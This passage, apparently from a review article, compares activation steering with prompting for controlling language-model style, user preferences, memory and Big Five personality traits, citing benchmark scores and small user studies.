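Prompting clearly performed best in the largest early comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen ways of making Gemma 2 2B and 9B include a given concept in their answers. Its 500 concepts came from labels that an automated system had given to sparse autoencoder features. The steering methods had 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

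For the prompting test, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the instruction is to refer to programming constructs and data structures, even where they are irrelevant, and the user asks for help making a cake.

An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

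score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores zero, as does an unreadable answer that mentions the concept in every line. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five requests and tested it on five others.

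| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Averaged vector | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

The score for prompting rose by half on the larger model, while the averaged vector's score did not change. A method can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. Averaged vectors were among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, with an AUC of 0.942. A linear classifier did almost as well, at 0.940, but its weights scored only 0.098 when the researchers used them as a steering vector.

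These results are better evidence about subject matter than about style, because many of the concepts were topics or particular words, which are easy to request in a sentence. The contrasting examples were also poorly matched by the standards of the style studies. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, and the model being steered wrote those without it, in answer to different requests. The averaged vector therefore included differences between the two models' writing and between the two sets of topics. This can't fully explain the vector's low score, because ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high with the same examples.

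The autoencoder did poorly partly because Wu and colleagues chose features by their automatic labels, which often describe individual words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and label features and came close to the LoRA adapter's score on AxBench, though still well below prompting. That explains how features could work for Scalena and colleagues, who also selected them from examples.

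### Why later comparisons disagree

Averaged vectors have still done worse than prompts in most of the comparisons from 2026. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control of personality, sentiment and language features on three models. On Gemma 2 9B, the harmonic mean score was 3.10 for a prompt without examples, 3.12 for a prompt with three examples, 2.56 for a trained vector called RePS, 1.98 for the averaged vector and 0.81 for the unmodified model. However, steering matched or beat prompting at the coarsest of three levels of detail, and fell behind as targets became more specific.

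Tests on a narrower feature of style, the use of analogies, gave a similar result. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared a prompt that asked for analogies with a neutral prompt, with and without a steering vector, on 300 test requests. Responses received a combined score for analogy quality, fluency and instruction following. On Gemma 2 9B, the score was 3.22 with the neutral prompt, 3.94 with steering and 4.54 with the prompt that asked for analogies. Steering achieved about half of the prompt's improvement on the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, but less than a fifth on Llama 3.1 8B.

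Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting and sometimes reversed it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a method to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations, using a different strength for each token. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas. Prompting remained better on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where a single direction was not enough for the more complex requests. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scored 0.36 to 0.47 higher than averaged vectors on AxBench. It still scored lower than prompting there, but higher on emotion, personality and truthfulness tests with all three models.

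Steering's advantage over prompting also depends on which prompt is used. In the translation study, steering Gemma 2 9B with features raised the probability of the target translator to 0.35, which was 0.12 higher than prompting with the description and 0.04 higher than prompting with the examples.

*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) tested how much steering adds to a prompt when a model generates text in languages with little training data. When the prompt had no examples, steering often raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, substantially, sometimes by ten points or more. The same settings usually helped less when the prompt included examples. The study's explanation is that examples already move the model towards human writing. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B were exceptions and seemed to benefit from combining steering with examples.

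This fits FleetPilot's results, in which five examples in the prompt accounted for much of the improvement. It also suggests that comparisons would be fairer if researchers gave both methods the same examples and tested a good prompt as well as a short instruction. *On representation steering* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers always start with a prompting baseline, and warns against vague claims that single-vector steering is efficient.

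### Hitting the target and keeping the format

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, November 2026) shows how steering with features can beat an instruction on some targets and what happens when the steering is too strong. Models were steered to write one question of a particular type, such as one about causes or alternatives, on a topic of debate. The prompt didn't name the type. The task isn't about style, but it has the same conflict between hitting the target and keeping the text good.

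Morise selected features by how often they are active in different sets of text. For a feature that is active with probability p in one set and q in another, the difference between the sets is

j = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

where H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. A feature that is active 80% of the time in questions about causes and 20% of the time in other questions scores 0.28 bits. One that is active half the time in both scores zero.

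This score is a form of the mutual information that Scalena and colleagues used, but Morise's algorithm estimates how adding each feature would change the activity of all the others. It then picks the feature that brings the whole pattern closest to the target, rather than ranking features one by one. It also rejects features that would move the text too far from questions in general, which is meant to protect fluency.

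Qwen3.6-27B classified 200 outputs per setting by question type and rated each one's fluency and format from 0 to 5. The table shows the share of Gemma 2 9B's questions that were of the intended type, counting only settings with a fluency and format score of at least 4.9. The prompt used for comparison was a direct request for that type.

| Type of question | Prompt | Steering at layer 20 | Steering at layer 31 |
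|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.975 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| Causes | 0.940 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Scope | 0.255 | 0.640 | 0.925 |
| Consequences | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.960 |
| Implementation | 0.750 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Evidence | 0.910 | 0.760 | 0.995 |
| Alternatives | 0.910 | 0.965 | 0.940 |

Steering at layer 31 beat the prompt on five of the seven types. About three-quarters of its total lead came from questions about scope, where the prompt did so badly that a clearer instruction might have closed most of the gap. Each steering score is the best of up to 34 combinations of settings, while the prompt had no strength setting to tune.

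On Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the steering strength at first produced more questions of the intended type with little harm to fluency or format. Past some strength, both got worse. This happened at a lower strength for questions about causes and evidence, perhaps because the unsteered model rarely generated them and needed stronger steering to do so.

Morise also added a vector at a single token, found almost no trace of it in the next token's activation at the same layer, and concluded that steering must continue at every token. The two findings are compatible, although this conclusion seems to contradict Zhu and Zhu. A vector added after layer 16 can affect the next token only through later layers or through the word the model picks, and a measurement at layer 16 would miss anything that passed through the later layers.

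### Reasons to steer when a prompt works as well

Steering gives finer control than a prompt over how strong the effect is, but the useful range of strengths can be narrow, and someone has to find it for each vector. In the translation study that range was roughly 3 to 10, and in AxBench a higher strength always made answers less relevant to the request.

A vector takes up no space in the prompt, which matters most when it replaces a long set of examples and much less when it replaces a sentence such as "use analogies". Examples take less computation if a system can process them once and store the result, as it could if it used the same 20 paragraphs by a translator throughout a novel. Vectors may also help in long conversations. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, note that prompted models can drift as a conversation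 goes on, whereas a system can keep adding a vector at every token.

Diallo and colleagues argue that vectors can also capture styles that are hard to put into words. The translators' styles are a good example, since GPT-4o's descriptions of them worked less well than either examples or features on both Gemma models. But prompting with examples doesn't require anyone to describe the style either. On Gemma 2 9B, examples achieved two-thirds of the improvement that features made over descriptions, so steering's advantages over examples there are the remaining third and a shorter prompt.

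## Sliders for stated preferences, and vectors as memory

People also want assistants to respect their preferences about content, such as cheap restaurants or any music except jazz. A user can state such a preference in a sentence, so turning it into a vector doesn't require samples of the user's writing. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that let users set the strength of a preference or have the system estimate it. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) stored the effect of a user's sentence on the activations and tested whether this stored effect could replace the sentence in a later conversation.

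### A scale from budget to luxury

Bo and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that people often leave what matters most to them out of their requests. In their example, a low-income user writes "I want to treat myself!" and gets suggestions for Michelin-starred restaurants. The researchers represent each preference as a number on a scale between two opposite traits. On the cost scale, positive numbers mean luxury, negative numbers mean budget, and zero is neutral.

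| Dimension | Negative end | Positive end | Opening request in the user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Budget | Luxury | A present for a friend who likes jewellery |
| Ambiance | Touristy | Hipster | Things to do on holiday in Paris |
| Age | Kids | Adults | Meal prep recipes |
| Culture | Asian | American | Date night restaurants in San Francisco |
| Time | Evening | Morning | None |

To make a vector for cost, they had GPT-4o write answers that would satisfy users at each end of the scale. This gave better results than lists of adjectives or real Yelp reviews. They ran the answers through the model and trained a logistic regression classifier at each layer to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights became the steering vector v, and they steered at the layers where the classifiers were most accurate:

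h' = h + dv

Here d is the user's position on the scale and takes the place of α. To apply several preferences at once, the method adds one such term for each.

Neither choice is ideal, because classifier weights steered worse than averaged vectors in AxBench, and the layers where classifiers do best aren't always the best ones to steer. Content leakage matters less here because the vector is supposed to change the subject matter. For example, a luxury vector would have failed if it only made the model describe Olive Garden in grander language.

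A single scale can't express every preference. Someone who likes Asian and American food equally would be at zero on the culture scale, and so would someone who wants Italian.

The researchers first tested the vectors on five open models without any users. They measured the preference in an answer by comparing the answer with Yelp reviews typical of each end of the scale, such as reviews of the cheapest and most expensive places. Steering varied the intensity of a preference, worked alongside prompts that stated one, and could combine several. The measure doesn't check prices, so an answer that describes a costly bracelet as "affordable" might still count as favoring a low budget.

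### Select, calibrate or learn

Bo and colleagues built three chatbots that differ in how they set d:

- SELECT shows a slider, and the user moves it towards budget or luxury.
- CALIBRATE shows pairs of answers written at different strengths before the conversation starts. The user picks the better one, and the system uses the choice to set the strengths for the next pair.
- LEARN estimates d from the user's messages during the conversation and displays the estimate.

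CALIBRATE addresses a weakness of sliders, which is that two people may mean different things by "70% luxury". LEARN requires no setup and updates its estimate after each message:

new d = old d + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

A sentiment classifier supplies the dissatisfaction score, which rises with the probability that the message is negative or neutral. The direction is +1 or −1, depending on whether the message is closer in meaning to phrases such as "I want more luxury" or "I want lower cost". The function p rescales the product of the two to the range of strengths that works for the model. If a user complains about high prices, dissatisfaction might be 0.8 and the direction −1. With a p that halves its input, d would move from 0 to −0.4, towards budget.

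In simulated conversations, this rule learned hidden preferences. Real conversations may be harder, because the rule has no option for messages unrelated to cost. It would have to treat a complaint like "None of these is near my hotel" as a request for either more luxury or lower cost. Even a neutral question could shift the estimate a little.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* also uses feedback to adjust steering, in an assistant that decides when to interrupt and how to phrase its suggestions. In simulations, the adjustment performed about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which retrains the model. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. The assistant had also been trained on the simulated preferences of 1,000 invented people, so these gains may not be due to steering alone.

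### What the 14 participants preferred

Fourteen people each tried every interface (a within-subjects design), which removes some of the noise from comparing different people. The tasks began with the four requests in the table and continued as ordinary conversations. Bo and colleagues compared the strength of steering with each user's real preferences, collected ratings and interviewed the participants.

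The steered chatbots matched users' preferences better than a chatbot that users could control only through prompts. In the final version of the study, however, users' ratings of satisfaction, sense of control and likelihood of use did not differ significantly. Users rated the steered chatbots higher only on perceived persistency, or how well a chatbot seemed to keep to a preference.

Participants preferred different interfaces depending on how much they valued control, ease of use and transparency. SELECT gives the most direct control, while CALIBRATE takes time before the conversation can begin. LEARN requires the least effort from the user, but the system has to interpret what the user meant.

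A study of 14 people can reveal reasons why people might like or dislike an interface, but it is too small to rank the three reliably. In a two-sided test, at least 12 of the 14 would have to prefer one interface to another for the difference to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, since 11 gives a p-value of 0.057. The lack of a significant difference in satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the interfaces were equally satisfying. The researchers also acknowledge that their baseline was weak and their models small.

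A stronger baseline would offer the same slider without steering. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants adjusted eight personality traits on five-point sliders, and the system wrote the current values into the prompt with every message. This makes a slider possible even with a closed model. A study that only compares steering sliders with typing can't show whether any benefit comes from the vectors or from the slider itself.

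The same problem affects the more favourable results that Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, obtained with 16 participants. Their interface uses their earlier sampling method to find one to three style axes for a prompt and turns each into a slider. It applies them as

h' = h + ‖h‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

where each v has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. Setting one slider to 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as the activation itself, which gives α a clearer meaning than in most of the earlier methods.

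Participants revised five drafts with the sliders and five by typing instructions to the same model. On seven-point scales, the median rating for effort was 2 with the sliders and 6 with typed instructions, and for frustration it was 2 with the sliders and 5 with typed instructions. Median perceived success was 6 with both. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 with typed instructions, even though the model took about 15 seconds to respond to a slider. Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the sliders overall, a result that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

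Participants wanted to adjust the qualities that the sliders offered, but 15 of 16 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One person wanted a storm description to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't describe the change in words, then found a slider called "Dissonance" and liked it. This suggests that much of the sliders' value lies in showing people options. A system could also do this with buttons that add an instruction to the prompt.

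### Storing what a user said

A slider stays at the number the user or the system chose, whereas Jumle's memory has to carry over something the user mentioned in passing. For example, if a user writes "I can't stand jazz music" on Monday, an assistant shouldn't recommend jazz on Friday, even though that sentence isn't in Friday's conversation.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, had already used vectors to store skills for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. They contrasted activations from successful and failed attempts, or from useful and useless steps within a failed attempt, and added the resulting vectors during similar tasks. In a simulated household, Qwen3-8B completed 39.6% of tasks without memory, 56.7% with vectors, 62.7% with written workflows and 66.4% with both. They kept facts and preferences about the user in text, assuming these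 don't belong in activations. Jumle tested that assumption on Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Storing the remark about jazz takes four steps:

1. Give the model the sentence "I can't stand jazz music", followed by an ordinary message such as "I want to discover some new music". Record the activations for the second message at three late layers.
2. Run the second message again with a reference text, or nothing, in place of the sentence about jazz.
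3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and average over the message's tokens, giving more weight to those where the model is less certain what comes next. The result is the shift, Δ.
4. Store Δ under a key, a vector that represents the situation. The key comes from the activations for the second message without the sentence about jazz, after a correction for what all conversations have in common.

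Jumle used three such messages for each memory. As in FleetPilot, only the context before the measured text changes.

In a later conversation, the system computes a vector q from the user's new text in the same way as the key and applies

h' = h + αgMq

Here M is a table of numbers that converts a key back into its shift. The gate, g, is 1 if q is similar enough to a stored key and 0 otherwise. Jumle measured the similarity for 100 generic prompts and set the threshold so that 95% of them fell below it. For the jazz memory, g should be 1 for a question about what to listen to while cooking and 0 for a question about tax.

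With the gate in place, about 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those without the memory. When Jumle forced the gate open, only 6% of the smaller model's replies and 10% of the larger model's stayed the same. These tests used one memory at a time, so they don't show how often the gate would open by mistake for a user with hundreds of memories.

### Dispositions and facts

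The memory worked far better for dispositions, such as being vegetarian, than for facts, such as the name of the user's dog. A disposition favours the same kind of answer to many different questions, while a fact matters only at a particular point in a particular answer.

Jumle stored 12 facts, including "My dog's name is Pepper", and then gave the model requests that needed them. At the best strength, at most 15% of the smaller model's replies and 12% of the larger model's used the fact correctly and coherently, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt. Doubling the strength made the models mention the facts more often, but mostly in loops, such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" when asked for the dog's name. On yes-or-no questions about the facts, the memory left accuracy at chance or lowered it, while putting the facts in the prompt raised it to 94%.

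Jumle's explanation is that when the prompt contains the dog's name, the model normally uses attention to look it up when the answer needs it, rather than carrying the fact in finished form. In a follow-up test on two small models, Jumle replaced activations from a prompt about a dog called Rocky with activations from the same prompt about Pepper. Replacing the activation at the name switched the answer completely to Pepper, while replacing the one at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. A stored shift contains nothing to look up and adds the same average push at every token, which for a fact amounts to a push to say "Pepper".

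The memory worked better for fifteen broader traits, such as being vegetarian or an early riser. An LLM judge gave each reply 1 if its recommendations suited the user, −1 if they went against the user's trait, and 0 if they did neither or the reply was incoherent. At α = 1, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 for the sentence in the prompt. At α = 2, the judge found 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger one's incoherent.

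Jumle preregistered the prediction that these traits would transfer at both strengths, and it failed. However, the first judge was unusually strict about coherence. A majority vote of three judges from other model families gave gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at α = 2. The memory worked well for vegetarians and vegans but had no effect for people with coeliac disease or lactose intolerance, for whom a wrong recipe could do the most harm.

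### How a dislike of jazz becomes a liking

For dislikes, the result depended on what Jumle subtracted in step 2. The table shows how much the memory changed the judge's score, averaged over seven or eight dislikes. Positive numbers mean the replies avoided what the user disliked. The last column gives one reply from the larger model to a request for music to cook to.

| Text subtracted | Smaller model | Larger model | Example recommendation |
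|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite: "I'm a huge jazz fan" | +0.23 | +0.25 | Lo-fi beats |
| Eight alternatives, such as "I can't stand rock music" | −0.38 | −0.37 | Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker |
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 | Upbeat jazz, funk or classic rock |

With two of the three references, the memory made the model recommend what the user had rejected. As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose one number in the activation measures how likely the model is to mention jazz. It is 0 when nobody has mentioned jazz, 5 after "I'm a huge jazz fan" and 3 after "I can't stand jazz music". The last number is also above 0 because the sentence is still about jazz and models represent negation weakly.

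- Subtracting the opposite gives 3 − 5 = −2, a push away from jazz.
- Subtracting the sentences about other music, or nothing, gives 3 − 0 = 3, a push towards jazz.

The real shifts followed this pattern. Jumle converted them into word scores at the last layer. For preferences stated negatively, shifts made with the opposite as the reference favoured words for things the user likes, while shifts made with the other two references favoured words for things the user dislikes. For preferences stated positively, such as a love of hiking, all three references produced shifts in the right direction.

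Even the version that works only changes what the model tends to say. If the user asks "Which music did I tell you I hate?", the answer has to include "jazz", but a vector that pushes away from jazz should make that word less likely. The assistant may therefore stop recommending jazz and still be unable to tell the user why. Similarly, on yes-or-no questions about preferences, the memory made the model generally more likely to give one answer, whether or not it was correct.

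The reversal of dislikes is the more reliable of Jumle's findings about preferences, because it was a registered prediction and held both across the two models and under majority votes of the judges. But it rests on few examples and two models from one family, and no human checked the judges' labels. Jumle reports that storing the topic and the attitude separately fixes the reversal when the system already knows whether the user likes or dislikes something, but detecting this automatically remains unsolved.

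### Seeing, correcting and removing a preference

With SELECT, the user can see that the system is steering towards luxury, and can change the strength or set it to zero. LEARN also shows its estimate, but the user influences it through further messages, which the system may misread.

A vector can have effects that its slider's visible number doesn't show. Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, and the median answer was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above neutral. Their interface helps users notice side effects by showing sample text for each end of a slider and highlighting what changed in the draft. Thirteen of the 16 participants used the highlighting. The interface also has a reset button and lets users create their own sliders when the suggested ones don't cover what they want.

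Jumle points out that people can't read a stored shift, which makes it harder to inspect than an ordinary memory. A specialist can convert it into word scores, as Jumle did, but a user can't open a settings page and read it. The user also wouldn't know when the gate had opened unless the interface showed it. Removing a memory is easy if each has its own table M, as in these experiments. If several share one table, the system would have to recompute the table from the remaining memories.

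Keeping the original sentence next to the vector would let the user read, edit or delete the sentence, but the vector might not match it. For example, the vector could push the model towards jazz when the user wrote that they can't stand it. A system that keeps the sentence can put it in the prompt instead, which worked much better than the vector in every one of Jumle's comparisons.

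## Personality traits, alone and in combination

A personality trait should show in answers on almost any subject, so it suits a vector that pushes the activations in the same direction at every token. Most researchers use the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes personality along five dimensions. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a separate vector for each end of each dimension, ten in all, named in this table.

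| Dimension | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive: likes new and abstract ideas | Consistent: prefers routine and proven methods |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable: organised and disciplined | Careless: improvises and ignores details |
| Extraversion | Outgoing: talkative and sociable | Solitary: reserved and independent |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate: cooperative and trusting | Self-interested: competitive and sceptical |
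| Neuroticism | Nervous: anxious and sensitive to stress | Calm: stable under pressure |

### The recipe for a persona vector

Feng and colleagues took their recipe from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Other studies use it with small variations:

1. Describe the trait, and have a strong language model write pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear. PERSONA used five pairs of instructions and 40 questions per trait, and kept half of the questions for testing.
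2. Have the model that is to be steered answer the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have an LLM judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and discard the failures. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, kept a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then take the difference of means between the answers with the trait and those without it.

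For the "consistent" end of openness, one instruction is to favour traditional, established methods, and the opposite instruction is to favour novel ones. A typical question is how a teacher should design next year's curriculum.

The same model writes both sets of answers, so the vector can't capture a difference between human and machine writing, which was the main doubt about StyleVector. It captures how the model plays a character when told to, which may be a caricature. The method also requires the model to comply with the instruction to play the character. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to give examples when the instruction contained the word "evil", so there were no examples to average.

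### One trait at a time

Feng and colleagues added each vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-4.1-mini score the model's answers to held-out questions. The table gives scores for six of the ten vectors, each on the trait it was meant to produce.

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
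| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability, so that vector could barely raise its score. Self-interest barely rose, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The results also depended heavily on the layer. At a strength of 1, the careless vector gave a score of 84.4 at layer 20 but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

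To check the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, three experts rated 200 steered answers without knowing the steering strengths. For each vector, the correlation between their average ratings and the judge's was between 0.88 and 0.94.

The comparison with fine-tuning used PersonalityBench, an existing test with about 90 questions per dimension. Each question describes a situation and asks for a response. Llama 3 8B answered the questions, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for each end of a dimension. Each score in the table is the sum of the two ends' ratings, averaged over the five dimensions, so the maximum is 10.

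| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 9.61 |
| PERSONA vectors | 9.60 |
| Prompt with a description of the trait written by a model | 9.43 |
| Changing selected neurons | 9.43 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 |
| Activation addition | 8.20 |

The vectors matched fine-tuning, although their scores varied more from answer to answer (a variance of 0.74 against 0.49). But several methods scored so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them. The vectors beat the prompt with a full description by 0.17, and nearly all of that came from openness and neuroticism. On the other three dimensions, the two differed by no more than 0.02.

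Results on PersonalityBench also cast some doubt on the claim that models resist being steered toward self-interest. Llama 3 8B scored 4.75 out of 5 when steered toward the self-interested end of agreeableness, while Qwen scored only 20.8 out of 100 in the other test. The two tests used different models, questions and judges, so the resistance may be specific to one setup.

### Choosing a mixture for each turn

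The scores so far are for single traits. Feng and colleagues argue that multiplying a trait vector by a number sets the trait's intensity, adding vectors combines traits, and subtracting a vector suppresses its trait. They tested this with a standard personality questionnaire whose statements they rewrote as situations for the model to respond to. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

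Persona-Flow, the part of PERSONA that works during a conversation, uses this arithmetic to change the mixture at every turn:

1. The model reads a description of its character and the current message, and predicts an adjustment between −2 and 2 for each of the five dimensions.
2. The system drops adjustments smaller than 0.5 in either direction.
3. For each remaining dimension, it takes the vector for the high end if the number is positive and for the low end if it is negative, and multiplies the vector by the size of the number.
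4. It adds the results together, and adds the sum to the activations at one layer while the model writes its reply.

In one example, the model plays Elena, a public defender whom a colleague invites to lunch just before a court deadline. The steering mixture was +1 for conscientiousness, −1 for extraversion and −0.5 for agreeableness. Without steering, Elena thanked the colleague warmly and said she was swamped. With steering, she wrote "Thanks, but I'll pass this time" and mentioned the next day's hearings.

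The extra prediction step added 0.62 seconds to replies that took about 11 seconds. Replacing finely graded values with only −1, 0 and 1 lowered the share of steered replies that a judge preferred from 83.4% to 75.2%. Basing the prediction on the whole conversation instead of only the current turn lowered the share to 80.9%.

Those preferences come from Persona-Evolve, a test the researchers built from 100 invented characters, each placed in eight successive situations with a changing mood. GPT-4.1-mini compared every steered reply with an unsteered one. It preferred the steered reply in 73.2% to 90.8% of comparisons, with Ministral 8B lowest and Qwen3-4B highest. On insight and depth, the steered replies won only 48% to 61% of comparisons.

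These win rates are weak evidence for steering. Persona-Flow has the model reason about what the situation calls for before it replies, while the unsteered model replies without this step. As with the preference sliders, a fairer comparison would put the same five numbers in the prompt. The judging prompt printed in the paper also labels the replies as steered and non-steered, and always puts the steered one first. If the researchers used it as printed, some of the preference could come from the labels or the order.

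Steering that successfully produces a trait can still interfere with the task. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), which also adapts personality to the situation, reports that steering towards low openness can make a model refuse to interact at all.

### Why vectors interfere when added

Feng and colleagues describe their trait vectors as approximately orthogonal, meaning close to perpendicular, but some pairs are far from it. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.75 for calm and dependable (an angle of about 41 degrees), 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and −0.71 for calm and careless.

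A toy example with two numbers per activation shows why this matters. Let the outgoing vector be (1,0) and the careless vector (0.6,0.8), both of length 1 and with a cosine of 0.6. To get a character who is outgoing but careful, subtract one from the other:

(1,0) − (0.6,0.8) = (0.4,−0.8)

Subtracting the carelessness vector from the outgoing vector reduces the push toward being outgoing from 1 to 0.4, and weakens the push away from carelessness by the same amount. Adding the two vectors instead raises the push toward each trait to 1.6, which may be strong enough to damage the text.

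Feng and colleagues reply that such side effects are small and add up predictably. At a strength of 2, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. When they added the inventive and nervous vectors at a strength of 1, carelessness reached 11.2, exactly the value predicted from their separate effects. They also held the outgoing vector fixed and varied the compassionate one from −1 to 2, which moved agreeableness from 85.3 to 98.4 but extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1. These checks are useful but cover only a handful of pairs, mostly at moderate strengths, and they leave out outgoing and careless, whose vectors are among the most alike.

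Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found much worse interference. They trained a classifier for each trait on texts labelled high or low, used its weights as the steering vector, and steered each trait at the layer where the two sets of texts were easiest to separate. They trained the classifiers only on unsteered activations, but a vector added at an earlier layer changes the activations that reach later layers, so a later vector acts on values unlike any in its training data.

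Sequential Adaptive Steering addresses this problem by training the vectors one after another. It trains the first as usual, the second on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered by the first vector at random strengths, and so on for each new trait. In the toy example, random steering along (1,0) makes the first number an unreliable sign of carelessness, so the classifier learns to rely on the second number, and the careless vector turns from (0.6,0.8) towards (0,1).

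The main test steered Llama 3 8B towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness at once. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower values usually mean more natural writing.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
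| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| The same, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Vectors trained separately nearly tripled perplexity and hardly changed the personality. Vectors trained sequentially changed all three traits a lot, but raised perplexity by 46%. The target combination was demanding because extraverted people tend to be less neurotic. *ActTraitBench* (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between the two traits in 94 people. Choosing good layers was as important as the training order, since the effect disappeared entirely when the layers were chosen at random.

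Hoppe and colleagues present the vectors as reusable parts that a user can mix with sliders, but each vector depends on those before it, so replacing one would probably mean retraining the ones that follow. The researchers acknowledge that the more traits are active, the weaker each has to be for the text to stay coherent.

### Do traits have separate directions?

Making vectors perpendicular doesn't necessarily make the traits independent. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered each Big Five trait up and then down, and had GPT-4o-mini rate all five traits from 1 to 5 each time. They then made the five vectors exactly perpendicular to one another and repeated the test. The table gives the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down for Llama 3 8B, where the largest possible difference is 4.

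| Steered trait | Its own change | Largest change in another trait | Its own change, perpendicular vectors | Largest change in another trait, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
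| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

Steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Making the vectors perpendicular reduced some side effects but left all of them large, and it made the text less fluent. In the worst case, steering extraversion up, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that making the vectors strictly perpendicular also made steering much less effective. Both papers suggest that the part the vectors share helps the model write well.

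Bhandari and colleagues think steering moves the model along a broader social axis, from a pleasant, capable and calm character to an unpleasant and anxious one. Some of this overlap between traits is realistic, since the Big Five are correlated in people too. But a side effect as large as the intended one is much more than a correlation of −0.44 would predict. The judge may also add to the overlap if it gives likeable answers good marks on every trait.

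In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used regression to predict trait scores from activations, and the resulting directions overlapped little between traits. Given Bhandari and colleagues' result, however, low overlap between vectors doesn't prove that they affect the text independently.

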